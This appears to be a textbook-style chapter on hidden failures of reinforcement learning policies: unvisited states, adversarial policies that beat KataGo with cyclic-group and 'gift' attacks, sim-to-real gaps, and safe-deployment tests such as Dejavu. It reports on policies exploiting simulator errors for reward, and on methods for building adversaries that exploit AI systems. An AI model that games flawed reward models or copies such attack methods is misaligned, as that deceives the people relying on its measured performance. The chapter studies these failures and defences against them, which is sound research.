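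## What does a policy do in starting states that training never sampled?

If no trip from the usual starting states reaches a particular state, making more of those trips won't reveal what happens there. The crash on the short route is different because the robot visits the state where it happens, so more trips eventually reveal it. Suppose the delivery robot always begins training episodes with its battery at least half full. The long route is then worth 9, and recharging first is worth 5 because of the delay. With less than 30% charge, the robot would break down on the way and lose 50, so it should recharge first.

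If the robot later starts with 20% charge, its behaviour depends on how it stores its estimates. A table still holds its initial values for that state. If they are all zero, the actions tie and the robot's choice is arbitrary. A policy-gradient method with a table also keeps its initial values there, because the gradient is zero in a state that the policy never visits. A neural network extrapolates from the charges it has seen. At all of those charges, the long route was worth 9 and recharging was worth 5, so the network will probably produce similar estimates at 20% and send the robot out. The same extrapolation is useful at 45%, where the long route is still safe and the table's entries are still arbitrary.

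The average return over the usual starts is 9 in both cases, and it would hardly change if one episode in 1,000 began with 20% charge.

### Familiar games in unfamiliar positions

An early way to expose such errors was to edit the state of a game. In the Atari game Amidar, the player earns points for filling in each line segment of a grid by crossing it, and the episode ends when an enemy touches the player. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) built an editable version of the game and started a trained deep Q-network from the usual state, except that one segment was already filled in. The agent had slightly less to do but earned only about a tenth of its usual reward.

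No policy can reach that exact state from the normal start. Witty and colleagues distinguish such unreachable states from states the trained policy visits and states only other policies would reach. Testers can produce the states only other policies reach by making the agent take a few random actions, or by letting a person or another agent play the first part of an episode. To produce unreachable states, they need a simulator they can edit. An agent might also score low in an altered state because the state is hard, so Witty and colleagues trained new agents in each altered condition for comparison.

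*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger test, which used about 30 variations of 17 Atari games, created by editing the games' memory. Most of the variations make the game easier or only change how it looks. In one version of Freeway, for example, the cars the player must dodge stand still. The agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames, and every type of agent scored significantly worse on the variations overall. The drop was smallest, at 20%, for agents that work with a list of objects instead of raw pixels. Agents trained with the IMPALA algorithm also got worse but stayed above human level on average. In the same study, 128 people practised an original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it and a variation. Unlike the agents, they coped well with the simpler versions.

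An agent can play Pong well for the wrong reason. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. Agents learn to rely on the opponent's paddle, and their scores fall when the opponent is hidden or stands still. In normal games, an agent that follows the opponent's paddle can score as well as one that follows the ball, so the average return does not distinguish the two.

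Most of these variations change the rules or graphics throughout the episode, so they test more than unfamiliar starting states. The variation closest to a pure change of starting state shifts the player's shields in Space Invaders by one or three pixels.

### Training on more levels

Another kind of experiment keeps the rules fixed and varies the number of starting states used in training. Procgen is a set of games that generate a new level from each seed number, so researchers can train an agent on some levels and test it on others. OpenAI released it in December 2019 and reported that agents sometimes needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they did about as well on new levels as on the ones they had trained on.

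Many experiments still use far fewer training levels. In *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), agents train on 200 easy levels of each game and then play an unlimited number of new ones. *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses 500 levels at the hard setting. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) trains each agent on only 20 levels of the game CoinRun and tests it on 500 others.

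The generalisation gap is the difference between an agent's scores on training levels and on new levels. It can look small even if little of the learned skill transfers. Suppose an agent scores 8 on training levels and 6 on new ones, but random play scores 5. The agent's score falls by only 25%, while its advantage over random play falls by two thirds, from 3 to 1. Blüml and colleagues therefore subtract the random score.

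A small gap also shows only that the agent does well on average on levels from the same generator. If an agent passes all 500 test levels, its failure rate could still be up to 0.6% by the rule from the previous section, and the test provides no evidence about levels the generator never produces. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested simulated two-legged robots once on each of 1,000 randomly generated terrains. Robots trained with a method that adapts the terrains to their progress crossed more of the test terrains than robots trained with competing methods, but they often still failed on many. Random generation doesn't ensure that a terrain is passable, so some of these failures may have been unavoidable.

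### States that serve only as targets

When training never starts from some states, the policy can also fail in states that training does cover. This can happen when an agent learns from a fixed log with the help of a predictive model. The model generates extra experience in sequences called rollouts, each starting from a state in the log. Developers keep rollouts short because the model's errors accumulate with every step.

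Suppose a log covers positions 0 to 5 in a corridor, an agent can move one position per step, and each rollout lasts three steps. A rollout from position 5 can pass through 6 and 7 and end at 8. The data then contain moves into position 8 but none out of it. The Q-learning target for moving from 7 to 8 uses the estimate at 8, which no update corrects.

*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) calls such states edge-of-reach. A rollout can reach them only in its last step, whatever the policy. If there are no rewards, γ is 0.9 and a table starts with a value of 50 at position 8, then bootstrapping gives positions 7, 6 and 5 values of 45, 40.5 and about 36.5. All of them should be 0. A network's errors can be larger, because raising the estimate at 7 may also raise the estimate at 8, as in the earlier example with w and 2w. The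 agent also prefers actions with overestimated values, so it moves towards the edge-of-reach states and the error grows.

Sims and colleagues discovered the problem when they replaced the learned model with the task's true dynamics, which should have helped. On a scale where an expert scores about 100, the score of a leading method, MOBILE, fell from 106.6 to 17.2 on a hopping robot and from 87.7 to 7.2 on a walking robot. It hardly changed on a running robot. MOBILE and similar methods subtract a penalty where the learned model is uncertain, which tends to be far from the logged data. Edge-of-reach states are also more common there, so the penalty had been suppressing the overestimates by accident. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so using the true dynamics removed the penalty.

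To confirm the cause, they built a simple two-dimensional task with 10-step rollouts in place of full 30-step episodes. Learning failed in the same way but succeeded once they inserted the correct values at the edge-of-reach states, which made up only 0.4% of the states in training. Those values are unknown in practice, so their method trains several Q-networks and uses the lowest estimate in each target. The networks disagree most where none of them has received corrections, so the minimum is low there. With the true dynamics, this method scored above 101 on both tasks where MOBILE had collapsed.

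Such a collapse is obvious as soon as someone runs the policy in the real task. The average return is much less informative when a policy fails only in positions that rarely occur, as happens in Go.

### How a weak player beats KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid. They try to surround territory and can capture a group of stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then explores how the game might continue. Search is measured in visits per move, and a few thousand visits make KataGo far stronger than any human in ordinary play. The world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 in July 2026, but he received a two-stone handicap and KataGo was limited to 20 seconds per move, according to a Hong Kong news report, 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI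 KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026).

KataGo learns by playing against itself, so nearly all its training positions come from games in which both players play like KataGo. A different opponent can lead it to other kinds of positions, even though every game starts from an empty board. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained such an opponent, called an adversary. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It predicted KataGo's replies during search by querying KataGo's network, but had no access to the network's weights. Training began with an older version of KataGo and moved to stronger versions, with more search, as the adversary improved.

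The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's, and it won 99.9% of games against a 2022 KataGo network playing without search. Wang and colleagues then restricted when KataGo could pass, which prevented this strategy, and trained another adversary.

The second adversary exploits a different weakness. It lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones, known as a cyclic group, and then surrounds and captures the whole ring. KataGo doesn't recognise the danger in time. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports a 97.3% win rate against the 2022 network at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, the adversary still won 72% of games. Amateurs can easily beat this adversary, so it does not win by being good at Go. Human experts have also learned to use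 the strategy without help from a computer.

KataGo's developer explained the weakness in an online discussion of *Beyond the Board*, an article about later attacks. Go has an enormous variety of races in which two groups try to capture each other. Self-play covers ordinary races well, but cyclic groups are rare, and what the network learns from ordinary races does not carry over well enough to races involving cyclic groups. The large number of games helps little, because a situation that arises in one game in a million would have appeared in only about 95 of the roughly 95 million games that the project's current training run has produced.

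### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new adversaries against each.

- KataGo's developer had started a small share of self-play games from positions with cyclic groups. The share was 0.08% from December 2022 and later rose to a few tenths of a percent.
- Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the improved KataGo. In each round, 18% of KataGo's games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play.
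- They trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, which some had suspected of causing the weakness.

The first two defences largely stopped the attacks they were trained on. KataGo with seeded positions never lost to the original adversary. New adversaries did much better:

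| Defended program | New attack | KataGo's or the new program's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Seeded positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| Seeded positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Seeded positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, continued from the earlier rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
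| Nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, and the others from Tseng and colleagues. Defended programs were harder to beat when they searched more, and the separately trained adversary in the table almost never won at 4,096 visits. But training that adversary took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program it attacked. To a human, the new cyclic attacks are slight variations on the old one and no harder to counter.

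The "gift" attack has a different cause. KataGo lets its opponent capture two stones. Normally it could capture one back, but here a rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids the recapture. KataGo's developer found that the network's predictions in these positions do not change when the rule does. Similar shapes are common in real games, where the rule almost never matters, and the network appears to treat these rare exceptions like the familiar positions they closely resemble.

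The vision transformer's defeats indicate that convolution is not the main cause of the cyclic weakness. Tseng and colleagues suggest self-play as a likely remaining candidate. Playing an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning does little to make a program explore unusual strategies, so both sides can share a weakness indefinitely. They recommend trying methods that train against a varied population of opponents.

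Later evidence complicates this explanation. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on a million games between strong human players, without self-play. Each network then played 720 games against the original cyclic adversary, starting from 24 positions that already contained a ring. The convolutional network lost about 70% of its games, so learning from human games had not removed the weakness. Rings are presumably rare in human games too, which would make missing data a better explanation than self-play itself. The other network, which alternated convolutional and transformer layers, lost 24%. However, Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against it, and newly trained adversaries beat all three of Tseng and colleagues' defences.

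### What the attacks imply for ordinary use

An opponent trained to exploit KataGo won 97% of its games against it, but that rate doesn't estimate how often KataGo fails in normal games. If one opponent in 10,000 used an attack that always worked, KataGo's overall win rate would fall by at most 0.01 percentage points. KataGo can therefore be vulnerable to these attacks and still play at a superhuman level on average. The attacks also don't prove that the newest version is equally vulnerable, because the latest version Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024 and the project released stronger networks in 2026.

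How much a rare weakness matters depends on who or what selects the states. A player who uses KataGo to analyse ordinary games may never encounter a cyclic group. An opponent with money at stake can create one on purpose, and may not need access to the program to learn how. The original adversary won 2.5% of games against the vision transformer at 512 visits without having trained against it. A delivery robot has no such opponent, but a change in its working conditions, such as an ageing battery, can make a rare starting state common.

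### Wider starting distributions

The obvious remedy is to start training episodes in more kinds of states. *DiscoGen* (2026) notes that training on a distribution of generated levels has helped agents generalise beyond the levels they trained on. Starting some of the delivery robot's episodes with a low battery would be enough to correct its mistake.

KataGo's developers had tried a similar approach before anyone discovered the cyclic attack. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes a week of extra training on a single problem from a 1713 collection, often considered the hardest Go problem. Earlier programs had failed almost completely on it. About 12% of the training games started from its initial position, 58% from positions later in its known or suspected solutions, and 30% were ordinary games. KataGo rediscovered most of the surprising moves that human experts had found and suggested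 new ones, although its estimates were still badly wrong in a few lines of play.

But this took a week on 28 graphics processors for one problem, and someone had to know that the problem was worth including. Cyclic groups vary in the size of the ring, the safety of the stones inside it and the number of free points next to each group, among other properties. Eight such properties with three possibilities each would give 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations. Seeding a few of them leaves most untested, and the attack was possible because the network failed to generalise from one to another.

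Choosing starts at random isn't a simple solution either. According to Jane Street's post, picking uniformly from all the recorded variations would mostly select positions near the end of the game, when little is left to decide, because the number of variations multiplies with each move. The developers instead made each stage of the game about equally likely. In a robot's simulator, random settings may similarly produce many states that are impossible or already lost. Training on them leaves fewer episodes for the starts that occur in normal use.

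An algorithm can also search for useful starting states. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, which selects combinations of environment and opponent that make training for two-player games challenging. Such methods can only use the environments and opponents available to them, and searching takes a lot of computing power. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training KataGo to resist them.

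## How does a gap between simulator and reality hide failures?

A simulator can cover situations that a real robot seldom meets, because it can start an episode in any state and repeat any action millions of times. But repetition cannot reveal a failure that the simulator leaves out. Suppose the delivery robot's simulator has no crashes on the short route. Every simulated trip there returns 10, and training converges to the policy that always takes that route. The convergence theorems hold and training meets the stopping rules, because both apply to the simulated task. In the real task, where a crash carries a penalty of 100,000, the policy's expected return is 0, while the long route's is 9.

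### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma bounds how much a gap between simulator and reality can change a policy's value. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits its first proof to Kearns and Singh in 2002. Suppose that values lie between 0 and V_max and that, for every state and action, the simulated reward is within ε_R of the real one and the absolute differences between the simulated and real next-state probabilities add up to at most ε_P. For any fixed policy, let D be the largest difference between its real and simulated values in any state.

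1. The immediate rewards differ by at most ε_R.
2. If the real task had the simulator's transition probabilities, the average values of the next states would differ by at most D, which discounting reduces to γD.
3. Going from the simulated to the real probabilities moves a total probability of at most ε_P/2 from some next states to others. This changes the average value by at most ε_P V_max/2, or γε_P V_max/2 after discounting.

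D is therefore at most ε_R + γD + γε_P V_max/2, and solving for D gives

D ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_P V_max / (2(1 − γ))

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, V_max is 100. If the simulated rewards are exact and ε_P is 0.01, the bound is 49.5, about half the largest possible return. A reward error of 0.01 would add only 1. Transition errors raise the bound more because a wrong next state can change all later states and rewards. V_max contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ), so the transition-error term grows with the square of the effective horizon.

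The lemma is somewhat too pessimistic. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) gives a tight bound that grows less than proportionally with the transition error. With ε_P = 0.01, a real and a simulated episode that start in the same state can be paired so that they diverge with a probability of at most 0.005 per step, and their rewards can differ only after that. The discounted differences then add up to at most 33, instead of 49.5. A robot that earns 1 per step and has a 0.5% chance per step of breaking down permanently reaches this bound. Its expected discounted return is 100 in a simulator without breakdowns and 67 in reality.

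The policy that is best in the simulator can be worth up to 2G less in reality than the truly best policy, where G is the largest difference between any policy's real and simulated values. The truly best policy is worth at most G less in the simulator than in reality. The policy chosen in the simulator does at least as well there, and its real value is at most G below its simulated value. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) also uses this argument. With G = 33, the loss can be up to 66 out of 100.

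A simulator that omits the robot's crash has a far smaller transition error. It gives a crash a probability of 0 instead of 0.0001, and a safe arrival 1 instead of 0.9999, so ε_P is 0.0002. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the lemma would limit the resulting error to 0.99. But for this robot, a crash and a safe arrival differ in value by 100,000, so the simulator overvalues the short route by half of ε_P times 100,000, which is 10. Comparing the simulator with ordinary data is unlikely to expose the problem, because the simulator predicts 9,999 out of 10,000 trips correctly and a log of 5,000 trips will probably contain no crashes.

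### Why training finds the errors

The lemma above uses the largest error in any state. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (Hemo, Sefi and colleagues, 2026) quotes a version that averages the error over the states the policy visits in the real task. This average depends on the policy. Simulators tend to be accurate where there are plenty of data, so the average can be small for the policy that collected the data but large for a new policy that visits other states. Suppose a simulator is exact except in one region, where its transition error is 1, and the robot that recorded the data spent 0.1% of its time there. The average error is 0.001 for that robot's policy, but 0.5 for a new policy that spends half its time in the region.

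Training also steers the policy towards simulator errors that make a route look better than it is. If the simulator predicts a crash on a safe route, the policy avoids that route and perhaps loses a little reward. If it omits a real crash, training pushes the policy towards the dangerous route. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, point out that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition, which a policy can learn to visit repeatedly.

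*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined neural-network simulators trained on recordings of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The rebuilt simulators predicted held-out recordings accurately, but none of the 10,000 recorded rows contained a fall. At most 0.2% of 512 simulated episodes ended in a fall, while the same policies fell in all 80 episodes run in a physics environment. Even when given the true history leading up to a fall, the simulators predicted one within the next 0.2 seconds in at most 12% of cases.

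The failed policies' simulated states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as those of the policy from the original work. The training task partly caused this, since only 12.8% of the velocity commands used in training were close to one of the 21 recorded commands.

Simulators based on physical equations have the same weakness. *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026) describes a robotic fish whose simulator computes the force of the water without accounting for earlier motion, so it cannot distinguish a large, slow tail stroke from a small, fast flutter. An unconstrained policy settled on the flutter, although the developers had fitted the fluid model only to moderate strokes and the real motor cannot reproduce such fast commands. As the paper puts it, "anything the model cannot penalize is free reward". The developers limited the policy to motions the model describes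 well. They never tested the unconstrained policy on the physical robot, so how badly it would have performed is unknown.

### Training on many simulators

Domain randomisation varies the simulator's settings, such as friction, mass or motor strength, from episode to episode. The policy has to do well across many simulators, and developers hope that reality resembles one of them. This can help with a rare crash if the developers think to include the crash in the simulations. If the simulated crash rate on the short route varies evenly between 0 and 1 in 5,000, the average is 1 in 10,000. The short route is then worth 0 on average, and the robot learns to take the long one, given enough simulated trips. If the developers vary only the robot's weight and the friction of the road, the short route never has crashes in simulation and the policy does not change.

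Even within the family of simulated versions, training usually maximises the average return, so the policy may fail in a few versions if it gains enough in the others. Outside the family, there is no guarantee. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues, 2024) says that randomisation is unlikely to succeed when no setting of the simulator matches reality.

Varying the simulator is also no longer universal. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) reports that robotics teams now concentrate on a single "validation sim" for which they know how well policies transfer to hardware. They know this from policies they have already tried, and a new policy may exploit a simulator error that the earlier ones did not.

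### Robust MDPs

A robust MDP replaces the single set of transition probabilities with an uncertainty set and evaluates each policy by its worst case within that set. Jiao and Li (2025), in *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, allow the real probabilities for each state and action to differ from the simulator's by a total variation distance of up to σ, which equals half the sum of absolute differences used above. The Bellman equation becomes

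Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ min_P Σₛ′ P(s′) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

where the minimum covers every distribution P of next states within σ of the simulator's. The worst such distribution takes a probability of σ away from the best next states and gives it to the worst state in the whole task.

For example, suppose an action leads to states worth 10, 6 and 0 with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, for an average of 4.6. If 0 is the lowest value of any state and σ = 0.2, the worst case moves all of the best state's 0.1 and another 0.1 from the middle state to the worst state, which lowers the average to 3. Jiao and Li's algorithm gets the same effect by altering the samples. It always replaces an observed state worth 10 with the worst state, and it replaces an observed state worth 6 one time in six. The algorithm estimates the cut-off and the substitution probability from the data, so it doesn't need to store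 the transition probabilities.

Up to constants and logarithms, the number of samples it needs is

1 / (μ_min (1 − γ)³ ε² max{1 − γ, σ}) + t_mix / (μ_min (1 − γ))

This bound is never larger than the earlier one for ordinary Q-learning, and with γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1 its first term is ten times smaller. The algorithm still has to visit every state-action pair, because the bound still contains 1/μ_min. The policy's real return is guaranteed to be at least its worst-case value only when the real transitions lie within the uncertainty set.

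Choosing the right σ does not necessarily make the policy safe either. The robot's crash corresponds to σ = 0.0001. With that setting, the worst case adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash to both routes, which reduces the short route's value from 10 to 0 and the long route's from 9 to about −1. The robot still prefers the short route. The uncertainty set includes the true crash risk, but it allows the same risk on both routes, so the robot cannot use it to identify the dangerous one. A designer could make the set larger for the short route, but would need some reason to distrust the simulator there.

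Other kinds of uncertainty sets can leave out the crash. Many robust methods measure distance by KL divergence, usually in a form that is infinite for any distribution that gives positive probability to an outcome with zero probability in the simulator. If a crash has zero probability in the simulator, it also has zero probability under every distribution in such a set, however large the set is.

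### Correcting the simulator where policies exploit it

Dann and colleagues improve the simulator instead. Ordinary training minimises its average prediction error. They choose the simulator that minimises

max_π | V^π(real) − V^π(simulated) |

so that even the policy that exploits its errors most gains little. Searching for that policy directly would be expensive. They prove that this worst gap is at most a constant times the best return in an "error MDP", which has the real task's transitions but whose reward is the simulator's error at each step. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore look for the places where the simulator is wrong. The method collects real data there, retrains the simulator and repeats.

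They tested the accuracy of the resulting simulators on five control tasks. The initial data under-represented sensitive regions, such as contact with the ground. In those regions, the method reduced error by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with ordinary training. On the pendulum task, the error in the sensitive region fell from 0.178 to 0.081, but the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076.

They also trained policies entirely inside the learned simulators and then ran them in the original tasks. These policies performed close to optimally on all four tasks, while policies trained in an ordinary learned simulator failed on three, although both kinds of simulator had used a million steps of data. The original tasks were themselves simulated, so a real robot could present difficulties that these tests lack.

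Like the theorems for deep Q-learning, the theoretical bound requires good coverage, and Dann and colleagues acknowledge that it does not hold if the data miss states that a policy can exploit. Deliberately visiting places where the simulator is wrong can also be dangerous for a physical robot. The method would probably not find the delivery robot's crash, because the error is only 1 in 10,000 and the measured error is zero until a crash occurs.

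### Measuring the gap

If developers cannot remove the gap, they can try to measure it and build a controller that tolerates it. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) does this for the gap between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator with random noise. For each state x and control input u, a simulation-gap function gives an upper bound g(x, u) on the difference between the model's predicted next state and the simulator's average next state. Unlike a single σ for everything, this bound can be tight where the model is good and loose where it is poor.

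They compute it as follows:

1. Choose a grid of states so fine that every possible state is close to a grid point.
2. For each grid point and each of a finite set of inputs, run the simulator many times and average the next states.
3. Fit the smallest function of a chosen form that lies above all the measured differences.
4. Add a margin for states between the grid points and another for the limited number of runs.

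The margins require limits on how fast the dynamics change between nearby states and on the variance of the noise. If the variance is at most 0.01 and each sampling margin is 0.1, their formula gives 99.7% confidence for each coordinate of the state with 1,000 runs per grid point and input. But the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of coordinates.

An earlier version of the method ignored the simulator's randomness. Sangeerth and colleagues tested a controller based on that version in the Gazebo simulator, using a small wheeled robot called TurtleBot. The robot hit an obstacle in 44 of 1,000 runs from the same starting position.

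The new function still compares average next states, so if the robot slips by one metre once in 10,000 steps, the average moves by a tenth of a millimetre. The guarantee also covers only the detailed simulator, which Sangeerth and colleagues assume to be close to reality.

### Letting real data decide

Some methods use the simulator as an aid and rely on real data for the final policy. Wagenmaker and colleagues trained a policy in a simulator to push a puck to a target with a robot arm, but it failed in all six real trials. They then used the simulator to train policies that only explored, ran these on the real arm, and learned the task from the resulting data, which worked in all six trials. The simulator got the precise movements needed to push the puck to a target slightly wrong, but the exploration policies only had to touch the puck in various ways, which doesn't require such precision.

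Hemo and colleagues use simulated data only to reduce noise. Their estimate subtracts a simulated quantity from each real sample and adds its average back, so errors in the simulator cancel out on average. Mixing simulated and real data directly would leave those errors in the result. Their theorem assumes that the algorithm has the ratio of each state-action pair's frequency in reality to its frequency in simulation. They note that the simulator cannot reduce noise from the real next state. A rare crash is this kind of noise, so the robot would need as many real trips to see one as it would without the simulator.

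### Dejavu: testing a policy before it acts

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) addresses a different decision, whether to replace a policy already in use with a new one trained in a simulator. Its method, Dejavu, tests the new policy (the candidate) on data the current policy collected in the real task. The candidate does not act there until it passes. Each step has a cost as well as a reward, and a policy is safe if its expected discounted cost per episode is at most a limit ℓ.

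Dejavu predicts the candidate's cost by importance weighting. Suppose the delivery robot currently takes the short route on 10% of its trips, and the candidate would take it on 20%. Each recorded trip on the short route then gets a weight of 0.20/0.10 = 2, and each trip on the long route gets 0.80/0.90 = 0.89. The weighted average of the recorded costs equals the candidate's expected cost, whatever the simulator predicted. In longer episodes, the weights of successive actions multiply. If the candidate is 1% more likely than the current policy to take each recorded action, the weight reaches 2.7 after 100 steps.

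These weights can become very large, so Dejavu caps the product, at about 2.7 in the experiments. It also trains candidates to stay close to the current policy. A robot that takes the short route on 10% of trips could therefore take it on at most 27% after one update and 74% after two. If the robot never takes the short route, its data contain no information about that route, and a candidate that uses it cannot pass the test.

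An average from limited data could be low by luck, so Dejavu needs an upper bound. It obtains one from an imaginary betting game against the claim that the candidate's cost equals the limit. The capital K starts at 1, and each recorded episode changes it to

K × (1 + λ(m − Y))

Here Y is the episode's weighted cost and m is the limit, both divided by the largest possible weighted cost. The bet λ depends only on earlier episodes. Low costs increase the capital K. If the true average were at or above the limit, the game would be fair or unfavourable, and the probability that K ever reached 1/α would be at most α. With α = 5%, Dejavu can approve the candidate once K reaches 20. Since this bound holds throughout the game, Dejavu can check after each batch of episodes and stop as soon as the candidate passes.

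The guarantee rests on these assumptions:

- No step costs more than a known maximum.
- The product of the weights never exceeds the cap.
- Nobody uses the current policy's real data, or the results of tests on them, to train or choose the candidate.
- The first policy is safe, or has passed a test of its own.
- Episodes are independent, and neither the starting distribution nor the real dynamics change.

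Because developers may want to update the policy many times, Dejavu divides a total error budget among all future tests, as EmpIRE does for its repeated checks. Dejavu's shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. If a candidate passes, its unused share goes to later tests, and if it fails, the next candidate can be tested on the same data. Tangri and Calliess prove that the probability of ever deploying an unsafe policy is at most the total budget plus the probability that the first policy was unsafe. In their experiments, this bound was 7.5% + 2.5% = 10%.

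This guarantee holds even with a poor simulator, but a poor simulator tends to produce candidates that exceed the limit or come close to it. Tangri and Calliess show how a larger gap between simulator and reality can leave candidates less margin below the limit, using a version of the simulation lemma that also includes differences in starting states. When noise is the main difficulty, halving that margin means that about four times as many episodes are needed.

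Dejavu was tested on three tasks in which both the training simulator and the "real" environment were simulations. The training simulator was deliberately too optimistic. In IcyLake, for example, its success setting was 0.50, compared with 0.30 to 0.40 in the "real" environment.

| Task | Each step costs 1 when the agent | Cost limit | Average weight kept under the cap | Real steps used per run |
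|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity | runs faster than 3.21 m/s | 5 | 0.80 | 9.57 million |
| PointGoal | is in a hazard | 8 | 0.92 | 8.65 million |
| IcyLake | is on an icy tile | 1.4 | 0.98 | 0.80 million |

Dejavu met its 10% guarantee on all three tasks, with 20 runs per task, and earned more reward than the other safe methods. One of these, HCPI, also tests candidate policies on real data but hardly improved its policy. Another, SPiDR, trains on randomised simulators and penalises states where they disagree. It stayed safe without real training data, but Tangri and Calliess had to tune its penalty for each task, which required trials in the real environment. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which learns in the real task, earned the most reward but often exceeded the cost limit.

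The table also shows that the second assumption did not hold exactly. Without the cap, the average weight would be 1. Capping weights can only lower the measured cost, which makes a candidate look safer than it is. If the average weight on HalfCheetahVelocity were 0.80 at every step, the theorem would allow an underestimate of up to 20, four times the cost limit. The evidence of safety there comes mainly from separate measurements of each deployed policy over at least 256 episodes, rather than from the theorem.

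Dejavu also limits the expected cost, not the worst outcome. If a crash has a cost of 1 and the limit is one crash per 1,000 trips, a policy that crashes once in 10,000 trips counts as safe. A stricter limit is possible but requires more trips. Dejavu restricts its bets so that no episode can take more than half the capital, which also restricts how fast the capital can grow. With a limit of one crash per 100,000 trips, the cap of 2.7 and α = 5%, approval takes about 1.6 million trips without a crash. The 3/N rule would require only 300,000, but the candidate itself would have to make them.

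When a log is short and contains no crashes, Dejavu keeps the current policy until there are enough data, whereas a simulator fitted to the same log would treat crashes as impossible. None of the three experiments tested this with a rare catastrophe, because every run contained many examples of speeding, hazards or icy tiles.

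## How can hidden failures be found or ruled out?

Dejavu needs real data, which may take more than a million trips to collect if crashes are rare. Developers who have a simulator can search for failures instead. Depending on the method, this produces an example of a failure, an upper limit on how often the policy fails, or a proof that it cannot fail in a particular model of the task. A search that finds no failures does not by itself limit the failure rate, and a proof about a model does not cover events that the model leaves out.

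### A humanoid that fell once in 110,000 episodes

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained agents to keep a simulated humanoid body standing. Each episode starts from a different standing pose, and a fall counts as a catastrophic failure. Training took just under 300,000 episodes. The median of the five tested agents fell about once in 110,000 episodes. At that rate, 10,000 random test episodes have a 91% chance of containing no fall. Even 300,000 test episodes, more than were used in training, have about a 6.5% chance of containing none.

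Their method uses records that training produces anyway:

1. During training, store each episode's starting pose, the stage of training, the amount of random exploration and whether the humanoid fell. Drop the earliest part of training, when it falls very often.
2. Train a second network on these records to predict the probability of a fall.
3. Draw 10,000 random starting poses and score each one with this failure predictor, with the settings for the finished agent.
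4. Run the agent from the pose with the highest score. If it stays upright, draw 10,000 new poses and repeat.

Scoring a pose with the predictor takes very little compute compared with simulating an episode. The finished agent falls too rarely to provide training data for the predictor, but earlier versions fell much more often. If they fell from the same kinds of pose as the finished agent, the predictor can learn from their falls which poses are risky. It can be useful even if its absolute probabilities are badly wrong, because the search uses only the ranking of poses by risk.

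Uesato and colleagues also tested agents that drive a simulated racing car, where the starting condition is the shape of the track and hitting a wall is a failure. The median costs of finding one failure were:

| Task | Random testing | Failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 110,000 episodes | 33 episodes |
| Driving | 1,000 episodes | 5 episodes |

For the humanoid, this cut simulation time from 77 hours to 6 minutes, though training the predictor took another 70 minutes. Drawing 100,000 poses at a time instead of 10,000 further reduced the median from 33 episodes to 11.

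A simpler method is to rerun the starts that caused failures during training. This took a median of 10,000 episodes on the humanoid task, but for one of the five agents, none of those starts caused a fall. An agent can learn to handle the cases it failed on and still have the underlying weakness.

### From one failure to a failure rate

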